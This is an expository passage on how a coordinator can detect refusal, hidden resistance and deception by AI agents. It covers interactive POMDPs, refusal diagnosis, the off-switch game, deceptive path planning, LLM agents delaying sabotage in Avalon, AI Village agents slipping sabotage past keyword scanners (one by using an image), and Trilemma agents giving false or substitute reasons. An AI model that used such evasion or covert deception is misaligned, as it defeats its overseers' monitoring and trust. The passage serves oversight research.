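The worker may also have beliefs about the coordinator. It may know, for instance, that the coordinator records late counts, and behave differently because of it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; the work dates from 2005) extends a standard model of decision-making, the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), to cover such beliefs. An agent in a POMDP doesn't know exactly what state the world is in. It keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation,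 and chooses the action with the best expected reward over time.

In an *interactive POMDP*, the observer is uncertain about the other agent as well as the physical world. Each type now specifies what the other agent believes, what it wants, and what it can do and sense. (The other agent can also be modeled more simply, without beliefs or goals, for example as a fixed routine.) To update its belief after each step, the observer first solves each type's decision problem to predict what that type would do, what it would then see, and how this would change its beliefs. It then gives more weight to the types whose predicted behavior made its own observation likely.

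Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. An agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which it hears from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After one growl, opening the door on the opposite side would lose 6.5 points on average, so it is better to listen again.

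In the version with two agents, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. Each agent can hear doors creak, with 90% accuracy, but can't see what the other does. An agent can treat the other as background noise that opens each door 10% of the time, but it can be more precise if it models the other's beliefs. In one case, with two turns left, an agent that does this predicts a 96.6% chance that the other will listen, because the other is unlikely to be confident enough to open a door. It can therefore put more trust in the growls it has already heard.

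In one-turn games, the two approaches had the same expected reward. With two turns, the modelling agent did better because it took into account that the other agent would also play differently on its last turn. With three turns, its lead grew because keeping track of the other agent's beliefs began to help too.

The agent in the tiger game already knew what the other agent wanted and was unsure only of what it believed. The framework could include a type with hostile goals, but the game doesn't show whether an observer could identify such a rebel.

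An agent's model of another agent can include that agent's models of others. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives an example in which Zoe runs into Ali at a bar, concludes that he probably works nearby, and the next day chooses a bar near that workplace. To predict her choice, an observer has to model her inference about Ali. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's numbering, a level-0 agent treats everyone else as noise, a level-1 agent models others as level-0 agents, and so on.

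Extra levels matter when the other agent is thinking ahead. A level-0 worker that wanted to undermine the count would delay it without considering how this looked. A level-1 worker might delay it only during network faults, and the coordinator would have to reason at level 2 to expect that. An agent may still fail to predict an opponent that reasons at a deeper level than it does. No agent can be optimal against all others, because it would have to model the other agent's model of itself, which leads to the kind of self-reference behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

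The amount of computation grows quickly with the depth of reasoning. With $M$ models at each level, an agent reasoning at level $l$ has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With three models, that means 3 at level 1, 9 at level 2 and 27 at level 3. With ten, it means about 1,000 at level 3, and each is hard to solve. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the work by tracking a random sample of possible situations at each level. This makes the beliefs easier to handle but doesn't reduce the number of possible policies to search.

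An agent can also reason too deeply about another. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that agents built on language models coordinate worse when they reason about each other at mismatched depths, because one of them then thinks too much or too little about the other. The paper proposes an agent that estimates its partner's depth from their past interactions and adjusts to it. This improved coordination in tests on four tasks, including two navigation games and a cooking game.

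### When the true type is not on the list

So far the observer has chosen from a list of types that somebody wrote. Suppose the late worker is compliant but has a scanner that sticks, which makes half of its counts late. The coordinator's list has no such type. After 20 counts, ten of them late, it would put the probability of "objecting" at 0.78, "undermining" at 0.22 and "compliant" at 0.0004. It would be more than 99.9% sure that a compliant worker was resisting, and further counts would increase its confidence.

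A test that can reject a single hypothesis, such as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's, can guard against an incomplete list, but it wouldn't help here because "objecting" predicts the pattern of late counts well. Adding a "sticking scanner" type would not be enough. If it also predicts that counts will be late half the time, no number of counts will change the odds between it and "objecting". The coordinator would have to look at something else, such as how long each scan takes.

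Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention a condition, *absolute continuity*, under which an agent's probabilities for the possible models converge as they should. Roughly, the agent must not have ruled out anything that can happen over the whole interaction. It is enough for the agent to give the other agent's true type a probability above zero. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave open how to ensure this in practice, and it seems especially hard for rebellion, where the possible grievances are so varied.

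*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that the set of options an observer considers can strongly shape what it infers, and that standard tests of inverse planning skip the step of coming up with those options. Experiments can therefore easily hide this dependence. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) likewise describes reliance on handwritten lists of goals as a limitation of both Bayesian and POMDP methods.

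### Learned models and hypotheses in words

An alternative is to learn from examples. In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues presented a neural network called ToMnet. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) describes it as learning to model other agents from their behaviour. Such a network doesn't need a list of agent types, but it depends on the agents it was trained on. If none of them rebelled, it will probably model a rebellious agent incorrectly.

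Language models can suggest explanations that no one listed. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a game-playing agent that does this for each of the other players. It works as follows:

1. A language model looks at the record of the game so far and describes, in plain words, a strategy that the other player may be following. It also sees the best earlier hypotheses, so it can refine them.
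2. For this hypothesis and up to five older ones, the language model predicts what the other player will do next.
3. Each hypothesis scores $r = 1$ if its prediction was right and $r = -1$ if it was wrong, and its value $V$ moves 30% of the way towards that score: $V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$.
4. A hypothesis whose value reaches 0.7 counts as validated, and the agent plans around it until the value falls below 0.7 again.

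A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to be validated. One wrong prediction then invalidates it, since even a value of 1 drops to 0.4. This rule works well for predictable strategies but badly for random behaviour. If a worker is late half the time at random, the correct hypothesis about it will make many wrong predictions and rarely stay validated for long.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios across four games without telling it which strategies it would face. In a two-player game based on rock, paper, scissors, it did better than every alternative against all nine kinds of opponent. Its rewards were close to zero or negative while it gathered information and rose sharply around when it validated a hypothesis. Without the scoring, GPT-4 named the right strategy only some of the time.

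Two results are a warning for anyone looking for rebels. In an eight-player version, a single game lowered one average because a minority of the opponents exploited the agent by playing differently from the rest. In a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect, the agent often found good hypotheses about its partner but still earned less overall than an agent trained by conventional reinforcement learning. Cross and colleagues suggest that it collected resources less efficiently.

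The agent also acts on its latest hypothesis by default if none has passed, which would be risky in a rebellion detector. A coordinator that did this might treat a worker as a saboteur because of a guess it had never checked. It would be safer to report that no hypothesis has passed yet.

More recent methods combine language models with the probabilities of inverse planning. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person work together on a construction, which they see from different sides. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal, compares the predictions with what the person did, and outputs a probability for each goal. *MindZero* trains a model to output both the hypotheses and their probabilities without the explicit calculation.

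*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* instead uses large statistical models, such as language models, to generate a small set of alternatives suited to the situation, and a separate symbolic model to reason about only those. This keeps the calculation manageable, but any motive the language model fails to generate is still left out.

### How well language models understand their teammates

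Organisations are beginning to use teams of language-model agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "deficient theory of mind" among six main ways these systems fail. Agents make wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do, and their coordination breaks down. One way to test for this is to have an agent predict another's next action.

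Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, ran a more demanding test using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and guide each other with hints. Each of the four players followed one of two hidden conventions. Under one, a hint about colour meant "play this card" and a hint about rank meant "keep these cards". The other reversed these meanings. Five language models read the first two rounds of 250 games and had to work out every player's convention. The prompt described both conventions, so the correct one was always among the options.

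When a player had received a hint, and so had given some evidence of their convention, GPT-5.4-mini misread them 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 misread them 11% of the time. Each player has three teammates, so Beaumaster and Schrater checked how often three copies of the same model all misread the same player. If the copies made their mistakes independently, this would happen 3.4% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% for Opus 5.5. The actual figures were 16% and 9%.

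The better model made fewer mistakes, but its copies mostly made the same ones. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player who had received a hint, the other three copies in the sample also misread that player 78% of the time. Three copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent observers. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text a model produces) but was no more accurate on these players. A team of four different Claude models did slightly better, even though its members were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5. Three observers from the team were all wrong 7.5% of the time.

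As with the network fault, the observations share a cause, but here the cause is inside the observers. If a coordinator asks three copies of one model whether the worker is objecting and all three agree, it has learned little more than it would from one. When there was no evidence, most answers named whichever convention the prompt listed first. Copies that share a default answer of "compliant" could all miss the same rebel.

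A model that is often wrong can still be useful, depending on which mistakes it makes. In another of Beaumaster and Schrater's tests, a coordinator assigned tasks to twelve workers, each following one of ten hidden rules. If mistakes were independent, the coordinator would have had to identify at least 65.5% of the rules correctly to do better than leaving the workers alone, and 77.9% if a bad assignment put a worker out of action for several rounds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified only 49.6%, but acting on its answers helped even when bad assignments did the most harm. Only 1% of its errors confused one kind of task with another, which was the more harmful kind of mistake. Similarly, a coordinator might do little harm by often mistaking a blocked aisle for a sticking scanner, but could do a great deal by mistaking objectors for saboteurs.

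None of these teammates was resisting anything or trying to mislead the observer, so the results probably overstate how well the models would detect rebellion. Deception makes the task harder, and people find it difficult too. Beaumaster and Schrater reanalysed data from the board game Diplomacy, in which players judged whether the messages they received were lies. The players judged 91.4% of messages correctly, but would have judged 94.9% correctly by trusting every message. Acting on their suspicions would have been better than trusting every message only if believing one lie did more harm than making six false accusations.

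## Finding out why an agent refuses

Suppose the coordinator orders a worker to count the shelves in aisle 7 and never receives the count. The worker may have made an error, such as forgetting the order. It may be unable to do the count, or may have misunderstood the order. It may have a competing duty, such as a count that another coordinator ordered first. It may object on principle, perhaps because people are working in aisle 7 and its rules forbid it to drive among them. Or it may be hostile and want the count to fail.

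Goal inference gives each of these explanations a probability based only on what the worker happens to do. The coordinator can usually learn more by checking the worker's circumstances and asking it questions.

### Reversing the conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, approached refusal from the robot's side. They listed five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an order to do something:

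1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: the robot is physically able to do it, both now and normally.
3. Goal priority and timing: the robot is able to do it right now.
4. Social role and obligation: the robot's role obliges it to do it.
5. Normative permissibility: doing it violates no normative principle, such as a rule against causing harm.

An observer can also use this list to diagnose a refusal. If an agent that normally obeys has refused, one of the conditions has probably failed, and knowing which one narrows down the cause.

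Misunderstandings and errors need questions of their own. Before an agent can accept or reject an order, it has to notice the order, perceive it correctly, grasp its literal meaning and work out what the speaker intends. (Briggs and Scheutz take these stages from research on human conversation.) A misunderstanding is a failure at one of these stages. An error can come later, when an agent that has accepted an order forgets it. With those two questions added, the coordinator could work through this list:

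| Question about the worker | Cause if the answer is no | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Did it understand the order? | Misunderstanding | Ask it to restate the order |
| Does it still remember the order? | Error | Remind it and see if it corrects itself |
| Does it know how to do the count? | Inability | Look for similar counts it has completed |
| Is it physically able to? | Inability | Inspect its battery, its scanner and the aisle |
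| Is it free to do it now? | Competing duty | Look at its other tasks |
| Does its role oblige it to obey this coordinator? | Competing duty, or an order from the wrong source | Check who may give it orders |
| Do its rules permit the count? | Principled objection | Change the part that might break a rule and ask again |

The question about understanding comes first because the later answers mean little if the worker has a different order in mind. Hostility has no row of its own. It is the explanation left when every answer is yes, so any cause the coordinator forgot to check, such as a sticking scanner, would look like hostility. A hostile worker may also lie in its answers. Before calling the worker hostile, the coordinator should look for direct evidence, such as the worker also interfering when another robot tries to do the count.

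Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their conditions with a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it checked its sonar sensors and refused because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it. The robot's safety rule allowed exceptions, so it walked when the person next gave the order.

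The promise removed the danger of a fall and changed nothing else, and the robot stopped refusing. An observer could infer from this that the danger had caused the refusal, because a robot with a broken leg, or one that didn't recognise the person's authority, would still have refused.

When the robot's software finds no specific reason for a failure, the robot says only that it cannot do what the person asked, which could be true for almost any reason. The function that turned failed conditions into explanations was also handwritten for particular cases, and Briggs and Scheutz left systematic tests to future work.

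A clarifying question can be just as hard to interpret. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) deals with orders that are ambiguous and morally problematic. If a robot answers such an order by asking which of two things the person meant, it may imply that it is willing to do either. An observer could record the question as a misunderstanding and miss the robot's objection. A generic request to be more specific is no better, because it does not explain why the robot failed to understand.

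An offer of an alternative is more useful than a stated concern alone. In an example from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can say that it is worried about safety, or it can say that it can't lift the crate safely but could fetch a dolly. The offer suggests that the robot wants the crate moved and objects only to the supervisor's method.

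### Reasons for refusal and who may override them

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue that refusing without giving a reason is irresponsible, because the user needs the reason to judge whether the machine is right. In their view, the reason also determines whether the user may force the machine to comply. The summary below uses examples from their paper.

| Reason for refusing | Example | May the user override it? |
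|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | The house has no food for a sandwich | No |
| Unsafe for the user | A surgeon orders a risky approach | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | Workers are near an industrial robot | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | Driving off-road would damage a taxi | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| Inefficient | Another robot is due to clean the floor | In an emergency |

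The difference between the surgeon and the industrial robot is consent. The surgeon gives the order, but nearby workers can't accept a risk on the operator's behalf or order the robot to stop.

The paper is inconsistent about danger to the user. In an earlier passage, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues would deny the user an override whenever obeying would lead directly to serious harm, even if only the user would suffer it. Their example is a guide robot that stops a blind owner from stepping in front of a car running a red light. One could reconcile the two passages by pointing out that the surgeon understands the risk and the owner can't see the car, but the paper doesn't include this explanation.

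They also want the type of evidence to depend on the reason for refusing, which helps an observer check whether the reason is true. A machine that says a task is impossible should supply a record of what it tried and what happened. One that refuses for safety should supply a safety analysis, and one that says it has something more important to do should show how its responsibilities rank. One that refuses because of a norm should name the norm and explain why it exists. The coordinator could check this evidence against its own sensor data, schedules and rules.

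To override a refusal, the user has to show that they have the authority and accept liability for what follows. Overriding a normative refusal also requires a dialogue about the norm. How the agent responds to the override can help to identify why it refused. A taxi that objected to the U-turn may make it once the passenger accepts liability, but a robot with an empty battery can't move no matter who takes responsibility.

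### Simulating a teammate's mistakes

People often depart from a plan without meaning to. If they don't know they have done so, asking them why may not help. *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, 2011) describes a robot built to look for the cause by simulating the person's thinking. *ACT-R/E* (Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, 2013) explains how it works.

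In one scenario, a robot and a person have orders to patrol the south area after they finish where they are. New orders then send them west instead. When the time comes, the person walks south. The robot goes through these steps:

1. It notices that the person's action differs from the one it expected.
2. It lists beliefs that the person might hold, including the correct belief that the next area is west and the outdated belief that it is south.
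3. For each belief, it runs a simulation of the person. The simulation combines that belief with the person's goal and the robot's own decision-making processes, and returns the action the person would take.
4. It finds that the outdated belief leads to walking south, concludes that she forgot the change, and reminds her of the new orders.

The simulations run in ACT-R/E, a computer model of human cognition. In this model, unused memories become harder to recall, and a little randomness affects both recall and the choice of action. When a person takes an unexpected path, the robot can therefore consider that she believes something different, or that she has the right beliefs but took that path by chance.

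To test the approach, the researchers showed 35 people videos of three robots responding to a person's unexpected actions in the patrol scenario and an office scenario. One robot used the simulations, another pointed out every difference between what the person did and what it expected, and the third followed the person without comment. On a seven-point scale, viewers rated the simulating robot 6.24 for intelligence on average, the one that pointed out differences 5.00, and the one that followed 2.81. The average ratings for naturalness, in the same order, were 5.67, 4.64 and 3.28.

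These ratings show that people like a robot that explains a mistake correctly, not how often it would explain real mistakes correctly. A related experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring that. Participants memorised a story and retold it to a robot, which used a model of memory to predict whether an interruption had made them lose their place. In a group of 11, the robot helped everyone who seemed to need it and raised few false alarms. Another 11 people told the story to a robot that gave no help. Trafton and colleagues later applied the model to that group and found that a robot using it would have helped over 70% of those who needed it and nobody who didn't.

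Both experiments dealt with honest mistakes. Someone who remembered the new patrol orders but disagreed with them might also walk south, and a robot that considered only memory failures would remind her of orders she already knew. The reminder would also test the diagnosis, since a person who had forgotten would probably turn west.

### Predicting refusals from known rules

An observer that knows an agent's rules for refusing can sometimes predict a refusal. How easy this is depends on the agent's design. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues describe machines that refuse every command from a fixed set, such as all tasks that involve private information, so an observer only has to know the set. Other machines examine a command when something crosses a threshold, for example when the battery is low. To predict their refusals, the observer also needs to know the machine's current state. A machine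 that learned from experience which commands to question would be the hardest to predict, because its rules would change.

The drones that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built for *R-HTN* follow standing rules called *directives*. Each directive is a test that is true when the drone is in a state it should avoid, such as inside a hazard zone. Before every move, the drone applies its directives to its current state and to the state the move would produce. If the move would take it into a zone, a "nonadaptive" drone stops and waits for a new order. An adaptive drone goes around the zone by choosing the move that leaves it closest to its destination without entering any zone.

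An observer with the same map can make the same calculation. Say an adaptive drone's destination is three squares east and five south, and a hazard zone lies directly south of it. Going east would leave the drone seven moves from its destination, and going north or west would leave it nine, so it should go east. If it goes west, its directive does not explain the move, and the observer should look for another cause. Likewise, a nonadaptive drone that stops beside a zone is probably following its rules, but one that stops in the open may be out of energy.

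Rules unrelated to safety can also make an agent refuse. In a second set of experiments, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues replaced the zones with monsters and the drone with a game character sent to collect gold. A directive to avoid monsters made the character a coward. It walked around monsters and gave up on the gold if a monster was standing on it. An observer that knew this trait could have predicted which orders the character would abandon. Predictions become less reliable when several directives apply at once, because the program then picks one arbitrarily.

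The search-and-rescue vehicles in *Moral Rebel Agents* also use explicit rules. One type, which combines a ban on entering hazards with a search for extra people to save, compares its situation before and after a possible pickup using this score:

$$U = 100\,\text{rescued} + 50\,\text{carried} - 100\,\text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}$$

Picking up a victim who is four moves away gains 46 points: 50 for the pickup, minus 4 for the moves. The vehicle considers only victims within five squares, so a detour nearly always looks worthwhile if there is room on board. The calculation stops at the pickup, so it usually doesn't count the assigned victim's death if the detour makes the vehicle arrive too late. A "dutiful" vehicle uses the same score but first checks that it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

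A rescue team could find out which type of vehicle it had by watching what the vehicle did when a detour would make the assigned rescue impossible. The type also affects how much the team can rely on the vehicle. In 1,000 simulated missions where crossing hazards took no extra time, vehicles without the check completed about 51% of their assigned rescues, compared with 81% for the dutiful ones.

Neither paper tested an observer, so the claim that these rules would make rebellion predictable is an inference. Even an observer that knows the rules could be misled by a hazard that only the agent has seen, as with the fallen pallet.

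### When the refusal shows that the plan is wrong

An agent may refuse because it knows something that makes the observer's plan a bad one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a model for calculating the value of this information. In the model, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure whether its plan is good for her. It can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, propose the plan and let her switch the robot off, or switch itself off.

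Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and being switched off is worth 0. If the robot goes ahead regardless, the expected value is

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$$

If the human knows which case is true and stops only the bad plan, it is

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

Letting her intervene is worth 4 points because she rules out a loss of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting a rational human decide is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

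Waiting helps only if her decision is related to the quality of the plan. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to go ahead. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $p$, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth $8 - 12p$, so the robot does better without her once she is wrong more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Their own model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human mistakes and any beliefs the robot may have about its plan.

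An observer that meets resistance is in much the same position as the robot. Suppose a worker objects to the coordinator's plan from the example. If the worker objects to 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, the chance that the plan is bad rises from 20% to 69%, and its expected value falls from 4 to about −10.8, so the coordinator should drop it. If the worker objects to 50% of bad plans and 40% of good ones, the chance rises only to 24%, and the expected value is still about 2.9. The coordinator therefore needs a record of how often the worker has objected to plans that turned out well and to plans that turned out badly.

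Mistakes in the observer's model can also lead it to dismiss a justified objection. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) studies robots that use a person's orders to estimate what the person wants. With a perfect model, such a robot can always do better than one that obeys blindly, because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own interests. But a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should. Adding irrelevant factors makes the robot more obedient, and it still does better than one that obeys blindly, so the paper suggests including too many factors rather than too few.

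It also describes a warning sign for robots that use the standard *maximum likelihood* method, which picks the preferences that best explain the orders so far. Such a robot should nearly always obey a person's first order, so if it is about to refuse that order, its model is probably missing something.

People can also show resistance by physically correcting a robot. In an example from the same paper, the owner of a self-driving car tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow. A car that models only journey time and the speed limit might treat this as a mistake. If its model includes grip on the road, it can learn from her correction to drive more slowly on snow. Similarly, a robot arm can treat a push as a disturbance and return to its planned path, or as a sign that the person wants a different path. Pushing takes effort, so people seldom do it if they are happy with what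 the robot is doing.

In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026), the agent that refuses can see hazards that the one giving the orders can't. The game is modelled on a blind person, the leader, and a guide dog, the follower. The leader proposes an action and can tell whether it would reach the goal, but can't tell a harmful action from an unhelpful one. The follower can tell all three apart and decides whether to obey. It gains a point for refusing a harmful action and loses one for refusing a harmless action.

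The follower's best strategy is to refuse harmful actions and carry out all others. (One sentence in the paper has the follower refuse unhelpful actions too, but the formula beside it and the payoffs both support carrying them out.) If the follower uses this strategy, the leader can infer from any refusal that the action was harmful.

The game assumes that the follower never makes a mistake, and Hornig and Mirsky have not yet tested it in an experiment. Even rare mistakes make a refusal much less informative when most orders are harmless. If 5% of orders are harmful, and the follower refuses 95% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones, only half of its refusals are justified.

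A leader can also get stuck even if every refusal is correct. Hornig and Mirsky call this a *safety trap*, a set of situations in which no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. The follower keeps earning points by refusing harmful actions, so it has no reason to avoid the trap. They show that if the goal is reachable from the start, a leader who plays optimally can avoid the trap by choosing actions that lead towards the goal. If it isn't, the follower can keep the leader safe forever, but the leader will never reach the goal.

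## Detecting resistance that is being hidden

Hornig and Mirsky's guide dog refuses openly, so the person giving the orders knows that its behaviour needs explaining. A covert rebel tries to give the observer no reason to suspect resistance. It chooses its behaviour partly to influence what the observer believes, so the observer can't treat that behaviour as straightforward evidence of what the rebel wants.

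In the earlier example, compliant workers are late with 10% of their counts and undermining workers with 40%. The coordinator needs about 11 counts, on average, before an undermining worker looks as likely to be undermining as compliant. If undermining workers are late with only 15% of their counts, the coordinator needs about 280.

The worker has also given up most of its sabotage, since it now delays five extra counts in every hundred instead of thirty. A rebel usually has to hold back like this to stay hidden, which limits the harm even when detection fails. But the coordinator measures only lateness, and a worker that is always on time could still be sending wrong numbers.

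People have long hidden their resistance. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the political scientist James Scott drew on fieldwork in a Malaysian rice-farming village to describe "everyday resistance", which includes foot-dragging, feigned ignorance, false compliance, petty theft and quiet sabotage. It is mostly the resistance of people who can't safely confront those with power over them. These acts need little planning, and each has an innocent explanation. A slow labourer may be tired, and somebody who ignores a rule may never have heard of it. Scott argued that historians who look only for open revolts miss most resistance and mistake quiet for consent.

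Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina studied a much simpler case mathematically in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017). An agent crosses a map towards one of several destinations, and an observer guesses which one by comparing path costs, much as in Ramírez and Geffner's method. The agent can hide its real destination by making several seem equally plausible, or it can make a false one seem likely. They count a step as deceptive if it leaves the real destination no more probable than at least one other.

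They also worked out how close the agent can get before this has to stop. Say a worker starts 10 metres from aisle 7, where it should be going, and 10 metres from a charging station, where it means to sit idle. The two are 12 metres apart. The coordinator considers them equally likely at first, then favours whichever the worker has moved closer to since it set out. Once the worker is less than 6 metres from the charging station, it must be more than 6 metres from aisle 7, so the charging station is the better guess whatever route it took. In general, this distance is

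$$r = \frac{d(s, g^*) + d(g^*, g) - d(s, g)}{2}$$

where $d$ is the length of the shortest path, $s$ is the start, $g^*$ is the real destination and $g$ is the false one.

This guarantee depends on the agent eventually having to reach its real goal. It doesn't cover an agent that is deliberately slow, because that agent doesn't have to reach any goal that would expose it.

### Games in which the truth is known

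It is hard to measure how well observers detect covert resistance in real organisations, because nobody has a reliable list of who was resisting. Hidden-role games assign each player a secret side, so researchers can check every suspicion against the actual assignments.

In the five-player version of *The Resistance: Avalon*, three players are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other. One good player, Merlin, also knows who they are but has to hide it, because the evil side can still win at the end by identifying Merlin. In each round, a leader proposes a team, everyone votes on it, and an approved team goes on a mission. Each team member secretly plays a success or fail card. Good players must play success, evil players may play either, and a single fail card makes the mission fail. The good side needs three successful missions out of five.

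DeepRole, which Jack Serrino and colleagues presented in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019), learned this game by playing against itself. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways of assigning the roles and updates it as the game goes on:

$$b(\rho \mid h) \propto b(\rho) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\rho \text{ fits } h] \cdot \prod_i P(\text{moves of player } i \mid \rho)$$

Here $b(\rho)$ is the starting probability of an assignment $\rho$, and $h$ is the history of the game. The middle factor is 0 if the history rules out the assignment and 1 otherwise. Apart from that factor, this is ordinary Bayes' rule. DeepRole gets the probability of each move by calculating how a player in each role would act. It doesn't use conversation, yet in online games with people it did better than the human players on both sides.

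The same reasoning works on a small scale. Suppose E is an ordinary good player who wants to know which two of A, B, C and D are evil. There are six possible pairs. A and B go on the first mission and it fails. The leader then proposes A, C and E, B votes in favour, and that mission fails too. E assumes that a good player approves the proposed team half the time, while an evil player approves it 75% of the time if an accomplice is on it and 25% of the time if everyone on it is good.

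| Evil pair | At the start | A and B's mission fails | B votes for A, C and E | A, C and E's mission fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17% | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| A and C | 17% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| A and D | 17% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| B and C | 17% | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| B and D | 17% | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| C and D | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

E now gives A a 70% chance of being evil, B 60%, C 50% and D 20%. Each failed mission rules out a pair for certain. The vote only shifts the odds, by an amount that depends on how E assumes evil players vote.

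A successful mission is harder to interpret. If evil players always sabotaged, a successful mission by A and B would prove that C and D were the evil pair. But if a team with an evil member lets the first mission succeed three times in four, a success raises the probability that C and D are the evil pair only from 17% to 21%, and lowers the probability that A is evil only from 50% to 47%.

### Actions and reputations

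In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) measured how often language models delay sabotage in the game Avalon. Agents built on GPT-5.1 played 18 five-player games with their reasoning time set to low, medium or high. Evil players let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in none of the six games at the low setting, five of the six at medium and four of the six at high. In 76 other five-player games at the low setting, they did so 36% of the time, so the zero in six was probably partly luck. Still, these results suggest that good early behaviour is weaker evidence of loyalty when the observed agent can plan ahead.

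In most of the games, the agents kept notes on each other from one game to the next. Across 50 games with the same five players, they developed reputations. After game 20, the two players with the most favourable notes got 46% more places on approved teams than the two with the fewest. But the game assigned roles at random each time, so a player's past loyalty was no evidence of which side they were on now. Some agents realised this, including one that warned in game 35 that relying on past games "can be a trap".

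The notes also make the agents look more perceptive than they were. The agents described one player, Bob, as "straightforward" 27 times when he was good and never when he was evil, but they wrote this after the game had revealed everyone's role.

Observers can also inspect the work agents produce. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes a sabotage game in the AI Village, a project in which AI models with their own computers share a group chat. Twelve agents were building a role-playing game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs had to get a reference to an egg into the role-playing game without the others noticing. The agents could call four meetings a day and vote out a suspect.

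They built scanners that searched new code for words related to eggs, and they extended the word lists whenever they caught a reference the scanners had missed. They caught Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each got an egg in undetected on the second attempt. Opus 4.6 used a picture, which a word search can't find, so a scanner built from past sabotage can miss a new kind. The results can't be used to rank the models, because the dice gave some agents more chances than others and some none.

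### Messages and excuses

An observer can check the claims in an agent's messages, but a message can mislead without containing anything false. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a workplace in which AI agents assigned tasks on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had privately told colleagues that they wouldn't work with Bob because he had harassed them. One of them had to be paired with him, and the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons. The agents had been told to keep private matters private, but nobody had told them to deceive.

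In 70 runs with open-weight models, whose reasoning the researchers could read, 135 of Alice's and Carol's 140 agents tried to avoid the pairing. Of those 135, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 said only true things but offered a substitute for the real reason. The remaining 28 didn't deceive anyone, and most of them simply declined to explain. (The agents arguably had good cause to protect their users. Covert resistance can be as justified as open refusal.)

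An observer with perfect records could have caught the false claims but not the substitute reasons, which were true. Most of the false claims were based on real past work, but other evidence contradicted the conclusions drawn from it.

Taraz and colleagues also used a language model to check whether the agents suspected each other. It read the records of all five agents in 82 runs with stricter confidentiality instructions and found 187 cases, across 60 of the runs, in which an agent suspected or concluded that another was being untruthful. Agents often became suspicious when another agent gave a reason that was easy to work around, such as a scheduling clash that affected only one proposed meeting time. They raised 62% of their doubts publicly, told only their own employee about 18%, and did nothing visible about the other 20%.

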